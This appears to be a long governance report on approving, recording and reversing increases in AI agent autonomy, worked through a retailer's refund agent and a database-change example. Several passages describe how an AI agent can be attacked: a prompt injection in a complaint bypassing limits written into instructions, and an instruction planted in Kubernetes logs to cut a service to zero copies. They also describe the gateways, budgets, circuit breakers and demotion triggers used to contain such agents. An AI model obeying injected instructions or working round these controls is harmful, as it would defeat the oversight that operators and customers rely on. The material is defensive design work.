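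The Cloud Security Alliance, which published Reavis's six-level scale, cannot require companies to follow it. A company could use the scale to require more senior approvers for higher levels of autonomy. But an agent that freely edits a production database within set boundaries would be at Level 3, the same level as one that issues refunds automatically, and it could do far more damage. The choice of approver should therefore depend on the possible loss as well as the level.

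*Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* has the most detailed rules but the least official standing. It is part of the open-source FSI Agent Governance Framework (FSI-AgentGov), which comes from a GitHub account called "judeper" and has no stated backing from a regulator or industry body. The January 2026 version relies heavily on Microsoft's business software. It sorts agents into Zone 1 for personal experiments, Zone 2 for teams and departments, and Zone 3 for agents that deal with customers, handle their financial data or make decisions that affect them. Each new agent in Zones 2 and 3 goes through four gates.

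| Stage | Zone 2 approvers | Deadline | Zone 3 approvers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design to build | Technical lead | 2 business days | Technical lead and architecture review board | 5 business days |
| Build to test | Quality assurance lead | 2 business days | Quality assurance lead, plus an automated security scan | 3 business days |
| Test to staging | Manager and quality assurance | 3 business days | Manager, quality assurance and compliance | 5 business days |
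| Staging to production | Business owner and manager | 3 business days | Business owner, change advisory board and compliance; legal if customer-facing | 5–10 business days |

If every approver took the full time allowed, approval would take 10 business days for a Zone 2 agent and 18 to 23 for a Zone 3 agent.

A companion document, *Agent Promotion Checklist*, covers moves between zones. To enter Zone 3, an agent needs approval from the AI governance lead, the compliance officer, the chief information security officer and the business owner, and from the general counsel if it will deal with customers. The checklist requires all of these approvals but later describes a committee "vote", so it is unclear whether one member can block a promotion.

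Neither document would require sign-off for the manager's request. The refund agent is already in Zone 3 because it deals with customers, and it has already passed the last gate because it is in production. Removing human approval is not a trigger for promotion. A company that adopts these rules should add it as one, and could reuse the final gate's requirements, which include a tested rollback plan and working monitoring.

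### How many approvers, and at what level

Adding approvers stops more flawed requests but also blocks more good ones. Suppose any approver can block a request, and each independently has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good request. With two approvers, 25% of flawed requests get through and 19% of good ones are refused. With five, about 3% of flawed requests get through and 41% of good ones are refused.

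Five approvers won't be very effective if they all read the same two-page summary from the manager. Each may also assume that someone else checked the difficult part. The retailer can reduce both problems by giving each approver a separate question and the original evidence needed to answer it. For example, the security engineer would try an unapproved $51 refund before signing a statement that the payment system rejects it.

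A central committee applies the same standard to every request and can see when several agents depend on the same courier data. But it would be overwhelmed at a company with hundreds of action classes. The alternative is to delegate approval according to risk. At the retailer, a finance manager might approve classes that could lose up to $10,000 a week, and the finance director those that could lose up to $100,000. The refund request would go to the finance director, but a version with a starting cap of 200 refunds could go to the finance manager.

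When the amount at risk determines who approves a request, people have a reason to split their requests. Ten classes that could each lose $9,000 a week would all stay below the finance director's threshold, though together they could lose $90,000. The thresholds should therefore apply to the total possible loss across all of an agent's automatic classes. Decisions with legal effects, such as credit refusals, should go to a senior approver whatever the amount.

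### Vetoes, conditions and expiry dates

Effective challenge requires that the independent reviewer have the power to force changes, and a veto provides it. A veto works best if it covers only the reviewer's own subject and the reviewer states what would resolve the objection. Under FSI-AgentGov, the reviewers' concerns lead to a plan with an owner and a deadline, after which the proposer can resubmit the request. A disputed rejection goes to the next-level approver, who has two days.

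The same framework lets people escalate a "critical business need" to the chief information officer or chief information security officer for a same-day answer. The manager could easily describe the Christmas rush that way. If the retailer allows such overrides, whoever grants one should give written reasons, and nobody should be able to override an objection that the change is unlawful.

Approvers can also attach conditions to their approval. *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* includes conditions with a deadline, risks accepted with an extra control in place, and missing documents that someone must supply. Its example of a deadline is "Complete bias testing within 7 days", even though a Zone 3 agent should have finished bias testing before it left the test stage. At the refund desk, up to 2,000 refunds could go unreviewed in those seven days before anyone saw the results. Important tests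 should come before launch. For anything that can wait, the gate should switch back on automatically if the condition isn't met by the deadline.

An expiry date does the same for the whole approval. IMDA recommends that an agent's authorizations generally last for a limited time or a single session, and the retailer could approve the refund class for 90 days. Someone would then have to make the case again with newer evidence, whereas without an expiry date the approvers would have to find a reason to stop. On expiry, up to 2,000 refunds a week would return to the desk, or about 67 hours of work at two minutes each, so the owner should get a reminder at least a month ahead.

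### When an approver does not answer

AWS warns that people may bypass the process or forget a request that waits days for an absent approver. It suggests automatic approval for low-risk changes and a backup approver for higher-risk ones. Changes in AWS's lowest tier already need no human approval, so automatic approval would matter only where a company had added an approver. Autonomy increases are in the highest tier, so an unanswered request should go to the backup approver.

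FSI-AgentGov escalates a request to the AI governance lead once an approver has taken twice the allowed time. At the last Zone 3 gate, that would take 10 to 20 business days, during which the refund desk would spend roughly $3,300 to $6,700 on review. The governance lead also sits on the committee that approves moves into Zone 3, so if the lead hadn't answered, the request would be escalated back to the lead.

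An approver's silence should never count as consent to removing an approval gate. Waiting another week costs the retailer at most $1,670 for review it already pays for, while approving the change without examining it could cost almost $100,000 a week. The backup approver needs the same expertise and independence as the original approver, which rules out the manager's deputy.

### Action classes closed to reclassification

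Some companies decide in advance that certain actions always need a person. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* for the third quarter of 2026, 49% of organizations had defined high-risk scenarios in which they prohibit autonomous AI decisions. Cybersecurity Dive reported 43% from an earlier KPMG survey, but the two surveys may not be comparable, so the difference is weak evidence of an increase. Neither figure shows which actions companies barred or whether their software enforces the ban. In the later survey, 73% of leaders were confident they could manage AI risks at scale. If the 49% and 73% figures cover the same respondents, at least 24% were confident without having defined any prohibited scenarios.

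A ban can mean that the agent may propose an action but never carry it out alone, or that it may not handle the task at all. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Bank of Singapore takes the milder approach. Its agents draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, but people approve the memos and make every decision. Dayos keeps its agent away from its riskiest IT tickets entirely. It plans to reconsider specific actions once better safeguards have worked in real use, whereas Taneja and Weber's exclusions are permanent.

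A closed list stops a manager from repeating a request until someone approves it. To preserve that benefit, only someone above the usual approvers should be able to reopen a class, and only at a scheduled review, not while a request is pending. The retailer's closed list might include refunds to a different card, which attract fraudsters, and any change to the agent's own limits, permissions or logs.

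The main objection is that a ban preserves human review without making it effective. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A company that closes a class should therefore use seeded checks to measure how well people review it, and could add an automated check before they decide.

### Sign-off for refunds and database changes

Suppose the retailer's engineers also want a coding agent to change production databases without approval. A mistake there could halt every sale, as one did for the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS. The retailer would therefore want more senior approvers, a narrower class and a shorter approval period.

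| | Refunds under $50 to the original card | Changes to production databases |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Refund desk manager | Engineering manager |
| Business owner | Refund desk manager, with losses charged to the desk's budget | Head of online sales |
| Technical lead confirms | Limits work; the gate can go back on | Staff have restored the database from a backup in a rehearsal |
| Security confirms | The agent cannot pay outside the limits or change them | The agent cannot delete data or reach the backups |
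| Legal confirms | Staff still decide refusals and partial refunds | The change does not expose personal data |
| Independent reviewer, with a veto | Fraud analyst | Database engineer from another team |
| Final approver | Finance director | Chief technology officer and chief operating officer, jointly |
| Conditions before launch | Outside check of 300 approved refunds; starting cap of 200 a week | Additions from a fixed template only, such as a new empty column |
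| If an approver does not answer | Gate stays on; request goes to a backup after five business days | Gate stays on; request lapses after ten business days |
| Approval expires after | 90 days | 30 days |
| Closed to reclassification | Refunds to a different card | Deletions, permission changes and anything that affects backups |

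## Putting the change into effect and recording it

Suppose the finance director approves the refund request for 90 days, starting with 200 automatic refunds a week. The engineer could now change "needs approval" from "true" to "false", but that would release every refund the agent proposes, which is far more than anyone signed. Someone has to turn the decision into a rule that software can apply to each refund. The payment system would pay without staff approval only if all of these conditions hold:

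- The amount is under $50 and equals what the customer asked for.
- The money goes back to the original card.
- The order has had no automatic refund before.
- Fewer than 200 automatic refunds have gone out this week, and fewer than 40 today.
- The agent is running the model, instructions and tools that the approvers assessed.
- The approval has not expired.

Every other refund waits for staff, including any for which the software can't confirm all of these facts. The manager didn't request the daily cap, but without it a fault could use up the week's allowance in a few minutes. The payment system also has to check the conditions and pay in a single step. Otherwise, if two requests for the same order arrived together, the system could check both before recording either refund, and pay both.

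### Why the rule belongs outside the model

If the conditions were written into the agent's instructions, a complaint containing a prompt injection could bypass them, while ordinary software applies the same limit whatever a complaint contains. IMDA adds that safeguards in prompts tend to vary between users, while a company can define a system-level rule once for everyone.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting of the software around the model, which a company can adjust for each task, tool and policy. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context. If a refund agent never holds the payment credential, an attacker who takes over the agent can only request refunds, and the payment system still applies its limits.

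A fixed rule can't verify that a photograph of a broken lamp is genuine. IMDA accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where rules are hard to define. The retailer could therefore have a second model send doubtful claims to staff, as long as that model can't release a payment that the fixed rule blocks.

### A reference architecture for agents that run servers

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this principle to agents that manage Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many machines. Such an agent reads logs and might restart a failing program or change how many copies of it run. An attacker could plant an instruction in the logs to cut the checkout service to zero copies. The October 2026 design therefore assumes that an attacker has taken over the agent completely, and relies only on controls that would still work in that case.

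The agent can reach the interface that controls the machines only through a gateway. For each request, the gateway identifies the agent and the user it is acting for, then checks the tool and its arguments against a policy. It checks the arguments because the same tool can set the number of copies to ten or to zero. The control interface repeats the most important checks, so a stolen credential is not enough to get around the gateway.

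How much the agent may do alone depends on the kind of action and on where it happens.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and settings | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to apply it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
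| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

When a call needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. The approval applies only to a hash of the tool and its arguments, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes, so at the refund desk, approval of a $38 refund could not release $380. The approval also expires, so one given on Monday would not release the money on Friday, after the customer had accepted a replacement.

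Each agent and session has a budget for tool calls, changes per period, model use and spending. A circuit breaker stops the agent and hands the problem to a person if repairs to the same object keep failing, the policy keeps blocking the agent's requests, or a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program whose real problem is a faulty database. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, because they can happen without an attacker.

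A breaker for repeated refusals would work well at the refund desk. For example, after refusing three out-of-limit requests in an hour, the payment system could send all refunds to staff until someone had investigated. A breaker that waits for an improvement would not work well there. Staff can see within minutes whether a restarted program has recovered, but no measurement changes when a customer receives money they were owed. The retailer would have to watch for bursts of similar claims instead.

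The paper reports no measurements, and Podala Narasimha accepts that a policy can't judge whether a permitted action is wise. The sample code also doesn't match the table. It allows restarts in production with approval but has no rule for restarts in development, so it would refuse them even though the table makes them automatic. That error is on the safe side, but the opposite error would give the agent autonomy nobody approved, so a company should test its running policy against every line of the signed decision.

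### Contracts for network operations

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that help run networks and cloud services. They propose writing each autonomy level, k, as a contract with five parts:

C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

T is the set of tools the agent may use, R is the evidence it must collect, and G is the set of gates it cannot bypass. U covers rollout, rollback and audit, and B sets budgets for cost, time and risk.

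| Level | Tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout and audit | Budgets and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summarize | Observations linked to their sources | Citations, redaction, rate limits | Record of tool calls | Faster searches, few false citations |
| Analyst | Also diagnose faults | Competing explanations and checks for contradictions | Stop rules; no unsupervised changes | Report that includes discarded explanations | Correct diagnosis within a time limit |
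| Planner–executor | Also propose changes and make approved safe ones | Exact change, preconditions, risk estimate, rollback evidence | Policy and network rules checked before each change | Staged rollout, signed change record, observation period | No broken network rules; quick rollback |
| Closed loop | Act continuously within a narrow range | Trigger for each action and proof of recovery | Strict limits, constant monitoring, automatic rollback | Signed action log, scheduled audits | Faster repairs, with limits on how often the agent acts |

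An auditor can check whether a run followed the contract by reading its trace, the full list of the agent's tool calls and their results. A run complies only if the agent gathered all the required evidence, stayed within budget, passed the gate before every change and followed the rollout and audit rules. An agent can breach its contract and still get the right result, for example by paying for a missing parcel before looking up the courier's record.

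Where a person still approves changes, Bilal and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer a fixed bundle instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the proposed change, its preconditions, the checks, the plan for a small trial, the rollback triggers and links to the evidence.

The contracts are a proposed template, and nobody has validated every part at every level. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act continuously. A gate enforces only the rules written into it, and it can pass a bad change if its information is out of date.

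### Raising the share in stages

In engineering, a canary is a small live trial of a change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses one for changes that an agent makes to itself. After passing an audit, the new version runs within tight limits and becomes permanent only if it meets criteria set beforehand. If it fails, the old version is restored. The trial needs an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it.

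The same paper suggests that silent running or human approval may suit agents that can alter records better than a live trial. But the refund agent already works under human approval, so a small live stage is the sensible next step. The retailer could then expand it twice within the 90 days. The costs below are based on all 2,000 refunds falling into the class, approval still taking two minutes at $25 an hour, and a thorough check after payment taking ten minutes.

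| | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–7 | Weeks 8–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic refunds, weekly cap | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Automatic refunds, daily cap | 40 | 120 | 400 |
| Worst case in one week | Just under $10,000 | Just under $30,000 | Just under $100,000 |
| Refunds checked after payment each week | All 200 | 75, chosen at random | 100, chosen at random |
| Upper bound on the error rate if the checks find no errors | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
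| Weekly cost of approvals and checks | $2,330 | $1,480 | $420 |

The first stage costs more than the $1,670 a week the retailer spends now, because staff check the automatic refunds more thoroughly than they ever reviewed the others. Nearly all the savings come in the last stage, so the manager will be tempted to rush the first two. The approvers should set the length of those two stages in advance and decide what happens if a check finds a mistake. If the checks found one wrong refund, the first stage would need nearly two more weeks of checks to reach the same 0.5% bound.

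In the first stage, the software should randomly pick one in ten eligible refunds. If it took the first 40 each day, the trial might cover only claims made overnight and in the morning. Random selection also leaves a comparable group of refunds with staff, which helps the retailer tell whether a rise in errors comes from automation or from a change in the claims. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests watching for unusual patterns of tool calls too. If the agent stopped looking up courier records, the retailer could halt the trial before anyone had confirmed a wrong payment.

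Each expansion is itself an increase in autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* would apply the promotion test to any change that allows even one consequential request the old limits would have blocked. Raising the cap from 200 to 600 is such a change. The finance director doesn't need to hold a new meeting for each expansion, because the original approval can cover all three stages, provided that the fraud analyst confirms the results before each one.

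### GovTech Singapore's coding assistants

A rollout can also expand by user, tool or system. For example, according to IMDA, the Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech), which builds the government's digital services, introduced the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026.

In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less sensitive data. The assistants could use their built-in abilities but could not connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, built a way to use a list of approved MCP connections, and had testers attack its safeguards.

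The second phase was just beginning in May 2026. It was to extend the assistants to developers in other agencies, then to vendors and contractors. Approved connections would start with the design tool Figma and later include others, such as the code platform GitLab.

Most of the lessons from the first phase were practical. GovTech fixed network configuration problems and simplified access to approved connections, which had required developers to maintain a complicated local setup. It also found that constant approval requests were a burden, so it let users choose a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can run some commands without asking.

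That last change increased the agent's autonomy, because some commands no longer had to wait for a person. It may well have been a good decision, since a sandbox limits the damage a command can do. But IMDA's account lists it among fixes for inconvenience, and a company that classifies changes this way can loosen its controls without recording a decision. The account gives no error rates and no criteria for ending the first phase, so it is more useful for deciding how to limit a rollout than when to expand one.

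### The autonomy register

The retailer needs a log of the agent's actions and a separate register of decisions about its autonomy. Software adds an entry to the log for every refund. People update the register, perhaps a few times a year, to record why certain refunds do not need approval.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that an action log include the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy, along with every tool call, its result, and any permission check or approval. A security standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, requires audit logs of security-critical actions to show the approver, the time, the details of the action and the outcome (quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, 2026). An automatic refund has no individual approver, so the retailer should put the register entry number in the approver field.

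The entry for the first stage might look like this, with names in place of the job titles.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | REFUND-01, version 1 |
| Action class | "Refund under $50 to the original card" |
| Old status | Human-approved |
| New status | Automatic for one eligible refund in ten, chosen at random |
| Limits | Full amount claimed only; one automatic refund per order; 40 a day; 200 a week |
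| Later stages | 600 a week from February 1 and 2,000 from March 1, if the fraud analyst confirms the results |
| Versions | Vendor's dated model release; instructions version 12; tools version 5; payment rule version 1 |
| Evidence | Staff accepted 1,000 proposals in a row; staff caught 10 of 40 seeded errors; an outside check of 300 approved refunds found none wrong |
| Dissent | Two reviewers warned that nobody would notice linked claims, such as several from one address. The fraud analyst will search for these weekly |
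| Approvers | Finance director (final decision); fraud analyst; technical lead; security engineer; legal |
| Owner | Refund desk manager |
| Start date | January 11, 2027 |
| Expiry | End of April 10, 2027 |
| Reversal triggers | Errors found in checks, a surge in similar claims, or a new model; thresholds in the reversal plan |

The dissent field is easy to leave out because the decision has already gone against the objector. But if linked claims later cost the retailer money, the entry will show that someone warned of the problem and how the retailer responded. People may also object more readily if they know the record will include their objections.

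The register should list every action class, including those that still need approval and those that may not be reclassified. Otherwise, a missing entry could mean either that the action still needs staff approval or that nobody has considered it.

### Tracing a refund back to the decision

When the cap rises to 600, staff should add version 2 of the entry and keep version 1, because an auditor has to judge a January refund by January's limits. Version-control software, which programmers use to track changes to code, works well for this because it stores each version with its author, date and changes from the previous version. The retailer could also generate the payment rule from the register, or compare the two every night, to keep them consistent.

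An administrator might still rewrite the history, so each entry can include a hash of the previous one to make changes detectable. If someone later edits the January entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the February entry. Someone with full access could also recalculate every later hash, so the retailer should regularly send the newest hash to someone outside the IT department, such as the internal auditor. Terminal 3 keeps a tamper-proof ledger of each step its payroll agent takes, including actions its hardware blocked. These safeguards don't prove that an entry was accurate when it was written.

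Customer details should stay out of the hashed records, because deleting a name later would break the chain. The entries can instead point to a separate store with restricted access.

Suppose an auditor asks why the retailer paid a customer $38 on February 9, 2027 without approval.

1. The payment record shows the amount, the card and the authority for the payment: REFUND-01, version 2.
2. The action log for that order shows the complaint, the courier's record, the tool call, and the versions of the model and instructions that were running.
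3. Version 2 of the register entry shows the limits that day. The auditor checks that the refund met them and that the versions match.
4. The entry leads to the change request, the evidence and the signatures.
5. The auditor recalculates the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the entry since.

If the model version in the log differs from the one in the entry, the decision never covered that refund, even if the customer was owed the money. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes among its questions for companies whether their logs record the version of any outside model they rely on. If a vendor replaced a model without reporting the change, the log would no longer show which model was in use. The log can also be searched by entry number, so if the fraud analyst later found a flaw in the evidence, the retailer could find every refund it had paid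 under that decision.

### Log-keeping duties

The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, so they would apply to the retailer's credit and hiring agents but not to its refund agent.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, when they design the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
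| 26 | Deployers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

These duties start on the same dates as the Act's other high-risk duties (December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says the period must suit the system's purpose, and that other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period.

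Deleting logs after six months could make the audit trail useless. If a company approved a class of actions for a year and investigated at the end, the logs from the first six months would be gone. The company should keep each register entry for at least as long as the log of the last action that entry authorized, which is easy because the entry contains almost no customer data.

It is less clear whether the Act requires anything like an autonomy register. Article 12, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires logs to capture events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Removing an approval gate from a credit agent could be a substantial modification, so there is a good argument that the log should show it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace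 Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply and that companies should also record transfers of authority, oversight checkpoints and who owned the final decision.

Others read Article 12 more narrowly. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act never defines traceability and that its three logging purposes concern the system as a whole. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, but finds a stronger basis for richer records in Article 14, on human oversight. It argues that a company can't use a log to prove effective oversight unless the log shows what the overseer could decide. That seems the safer reading for a company planning its records. A European standard might settle some of this. A draft on logging was open for public comment until August 20, 2026, but the European Parliament's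 *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard under the Act, on quality management.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, organizations should plan changes to their AI management system and carry them out in an orderly way, according to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* That system consists of the company's policies, roles and processes, so a new rule on who may remove approval gates would fall under this requirement. Removing a single gate might not, and fits better under the standard's requirements for controlling AI systems in operation. The standard also requires organizations to decide when to keep event logs. The minimum is whenever the AI system is in use, according to Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs*.

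## Reversing the change

Suppose that in mid-March 2027, two weeks after the cap rises to 2,000, the weekly check of 100 automatic refunds finds four wrong ones, all based on edited photographs. The agent's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, which would mean 22 to nearly 200 wrong refunds a week. The retailer now has to stop further automatic payments, correct what it can of the earlier ones, and restore human approval, all of which takes more than switching the approval gate back on.

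### Stopping, repairing and restoring approval

The gate holds only requests that arrive after someone switches it on. Other payments may already be queued, or may have failed and be due for an automatic retry, so the payment system has to check the action class's status at the moment it pays. Staff can then submit an ordinary $30 refund and confirm that the gate holds it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) calls for a manual kill switch that works in under a second, but the retailer doesn't need to shut down the agent, which can keep proposing refunds for staff to approve.

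Repair starts with the autonomy register, because every automatic refund carries the number of the register entry that authorized it. Thoroughly checking all 2,000 refunds from one week would take 333 hours and cost about $8,300. If 4% were wrong, reviewers would find about 80 wrong refunds, worth $2,400 at $30 each, and some customers wouldn't return the money. The retailer would do better to search only for claims with similar photographs. Cost would be a poor reason to stop looking for wrongly refused credit applications, because the applicants are still without credit and may have a legal right to a new decision.

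Some actions are much easier to repair than others. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository, which engineers can undo, with an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process, which they can't. Delay also makes repair harder, because other people and systems act on the results. Bilal and colleagues list delayed rollback among the main dangers at high autonomy, though this is a qualitative judgment, not a measurement.

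Restoring approval takes the longest, because it needs people with the time and skill to read the claims.

### Why a person is needed only on the way up

Many frameworks let software lower an agent's autonomy but require a person to raise it. *The Digital Apprentice* works this way. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes a design for agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines, and it requires no authorization to reduce autonomy. The design can also narrow the conditions under which a routine runs. At the refund desk, this would mean sending only claims with photographs back to staff.

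The costs of a mistake explain the difference. If the retailer reverses the refund class unnecessarily, it pays about $1,250 more a week for review. If it wrongly leaves the class automatic, it could lose almost $100,000 in a week. Speed also matters, because the agent can pay 400 refunds in a day while managers arrange a meeting. The manager, who would lose the savings, has a reason to wait for another week of data.

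Automatic reversal has risks. Someone could trigger it by flooding the desk with strange claims, and honest customers would wait behind the backlog. Human approval is also not always safer. If an agent restarts failed servers at night and no engineer is on duty, switching to human approval could turn a brief fault into an outage that lasts until morning. A company should decide for each class what the agent does after a reversal, and make sure someone is available to take over.

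### The Digital Apprentice demotion rule

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja demote a skill automatically if either of two measurements goes too high:

- the correction rate over recent outputs, ρ(W), exceeds a limit, ρ_demote
- the system's uncertainty about cases unlike those it has seen exceeds another limit, u_max

They leave both limits to the organization. They use a rate so that ordinary variation in an autonomous agent's output doesn't cause repeated demotions. To return from a demotion, the skill must satisfy the promotion rule again, and a human must sign a new authorization.

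The correction-rate trigger is slow after approval ends, because the retailer learns whether a refund needed correcting only if someone checks it. With 100 checks a week, a window of 250 checked refunds covers two and a half weeks. The uncertainty trigger needs no checks, so it could react to the first claims about a new product. But it would miss a convincing fake photograph that looks like hundreds of genuine ones.

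The rule for regaining autonomy is also odd. Promotion requires a lower correction rate than three windows earlier, so an agent with one bad window and an otherwise perfect record would qualify only in the third window after the bad one. With staff reviewing 2,000 proposals a week, the agent would become eligible within two days of the reversal and stay eligible for less than a day. Nobody is likely to have fixed the problem with photographs by then. For promotion to its higher levels, the Cloud Security Alliance more usefully requires that staff have found the root cause of any incident and verified the remedy.

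Weber and Taneja also distinguish three causes of a falling score. If the agent has become worse, they recommend a rollback and more frequent review. If the expert's methods have changed, the agent needs newer examples. If the scoring standard has changed, the organization has to rescore the old results before comparing them with new ones. At the refund desk, a new policy on faulty kettles could make correct refunds look wrong to an auditor using the old rules. The retailer can find the cause after it has stopped the payments.

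### How evidence thins after approval ends

Before reclassification, staff look at every refund. If 3% are wrong and staff catch a quarter of those, they correct 15 a week. After reclassification, thorough checks of 100 refunds a week find three errors on average. Each check is much more reliable than an approval, but far fewer refunds are checked.

| Agent's error rate | Wrong refunds a week | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Chance that 100 checks find at least four |
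|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 39% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20 | 63% | 2% |
| 3% | 60 | 95% | 35% |
| 5% | 100 | 99% | 74% |
| 10% | 200 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The third column is calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the error rate. A week without a detected error is fairly strong evidence against a 3% rate, but an agent with a 0.5% rate would have such a week 61% of the time. A single error is also an unreliable alarm, because an agent with an acceptable 0.5% rate would trigger it in 39% of weeks.

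*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes a design for agents that repair network faults, illustrates the same difficulty. The design demotes an agent for one category of incident if failures in that category exceed a threshold within a time window, and also reviews patterns of human overrides. But at the highest level of autonomy the agent acts without human involvement, so there may be almost no overrides to review.

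Checks after payment must therefore continue as long as the refunds are automatic, and they are an obvious target for budget cuts. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, a percentage of the savings pays for continued sampling. The retailer's 100 checks cost about $420 a week, a quarter of what it used to spend on approvals.

### Separate thresholds for lowering and restoring autonomy

The error rate for restoring an agent's autonomy needs to be lower than the rate for withdrawing it, or chance variation will keep switching the autonomy on and off. Suppose the retailer withdrew the agent's autonomy for the class whenever more than 1% of the week's checks were wrong, and restored it whenever the figure fell to 1% or below. An agent with a steady error rate of 1% would cross that threshold by chance about 20 times a year, and each time the desk would have to find reviewers or send them away.

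The retailer could instead reverse the change for this class when at least four of 100 checks find an error, and consider restoring it only after a separate check of 300 recent proposals finds none. The agent with a 1% error rate would trigger a reversal about once a year. It would then have a 5% chance of passing the separate check, compared with 74% for an agent with a 0.1% error rate.

This stability makes detection slower. An agent whose error rate rose to 3% would run for nearly three weeks, on average, before a week with four detected errors. By then it would have paid about 170 wrong refunds, worth roughly $5,000. The retailer can shorten the delay by considering the kind of error as well as the number. Two wrong refunds based on the same doctored photograph are a good reason to start sending all photograph claims to staff immediately, even though two unrelated errors might only need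 monitoring.

After a reversal, staff approvals are again an unreliable measure of recovery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if people approve more proposals without changes while rollbacks also rise, that is a reason not to widen autonomy. At the refund desk, this pattern would suggest that reviewers were missing errors that later checks found.

### Choosing the triggers

Audits are the best measure of ordinary errors, but they are too slow to catch a sudden fault. The retailer also needs other signals, and they don't all justify the same response.

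| Trigger | Example | When staff find out | Main weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited errors | Four of 100 checked refunds are wrong | Within a week | Small sample | Reverse the whole class |
| Complaints | A customer reports a refund for the wrong order | Days later, or never | People rarely report money they weren't owed | Investigate similar refunds |
| Incidents | A fault uses up the day's 400 refunds in minutes | Almost at once | The money has already gone | Reverse the whole class |
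| Anomalies | Claims with photographs triple in a day | Within hours | False alarms | Send that kind of claim to staff |
| Near misses | The payment system blocks three refunds over $50 | Almost at once | Reveals only what other controls stop | Pause payments and investigate |

Anomalies include changes in the agent's own behavior. Data Science Dojo's *Graduated autonomy for AI agents*, a training company's blog post, suggests automatic demotion after a spike in retries, a drop in test scores or an unfamiliar pattern of tool calls. The post reports no tests of these signals. A new courier database could easily cause all of them even if every refund were correct, so the retailer should probably respond to them by narrowing the class before demoting the agent.

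Incident rules need a definition of "incident" that suits the volume of work. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework automatically demotes agents at its top level after any significant incident. *Perspective*, an outside summary of the framework, gives stricter rules. Three minor incidents in an evaluation period lower an agent by one level, and a critical incident returns it to the lowest. If every wrong refund counted as a minor incident, even an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would reach three in about ten days. The lowest level is also too restrictive for the refund desk, because an agent at that level can only observe and report, so staff would have to work out every refund themselves.

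### When an approval should lapse without a failure

The finance director approved a particular agent for specific work, so the approval can become outdated even if every audited refund is correct. A new model may make different mistakes, a new tool may give the agent different information, and a new product line may bring claims the agent has never handled. *Perspective* describes a change of model as resetting the trust evaluation entirely. The retailer's payment system already sends refunds back to staff if the model, instructions or tools differ from those in the register, or if the 90 days have run out.

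A shift in the claims is harder to spot because no version number changes. The retailer could compare each month's mix of products, couriers and reasons with the mix in the approved evidence. If electrical goods rose from 5% of claims to 30%, approval could lapse for those goods alone. A changed tool may also need only a partial lapse. For example, a new courier lookup affects claims about missing parcels but probably not broken lamps.

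Retesting everything for each new model would be expensive. The first two stages of the rollout cost $12,910 over seven weeks, compared with $2,940 for seven weeks at the final stage, so each restart would add about $10,000. Four model updates a year would use up roughly $40,000 of the $65,000 that automation saves annually.

Carrying the old evidence forward loses money only if the new model is worse. If its error rate were 3% instead of 0.5%, it would pay 50 more wrong refunds a week, worth $1,500. The audits would trigger a reversal after nearly three weeks on average, by which time the extra loss would be a little over $4,000, so ordinary errors don't justify a $10,000 restart. A rare fault might justify one, since it could cost almost $100,000 in one week.

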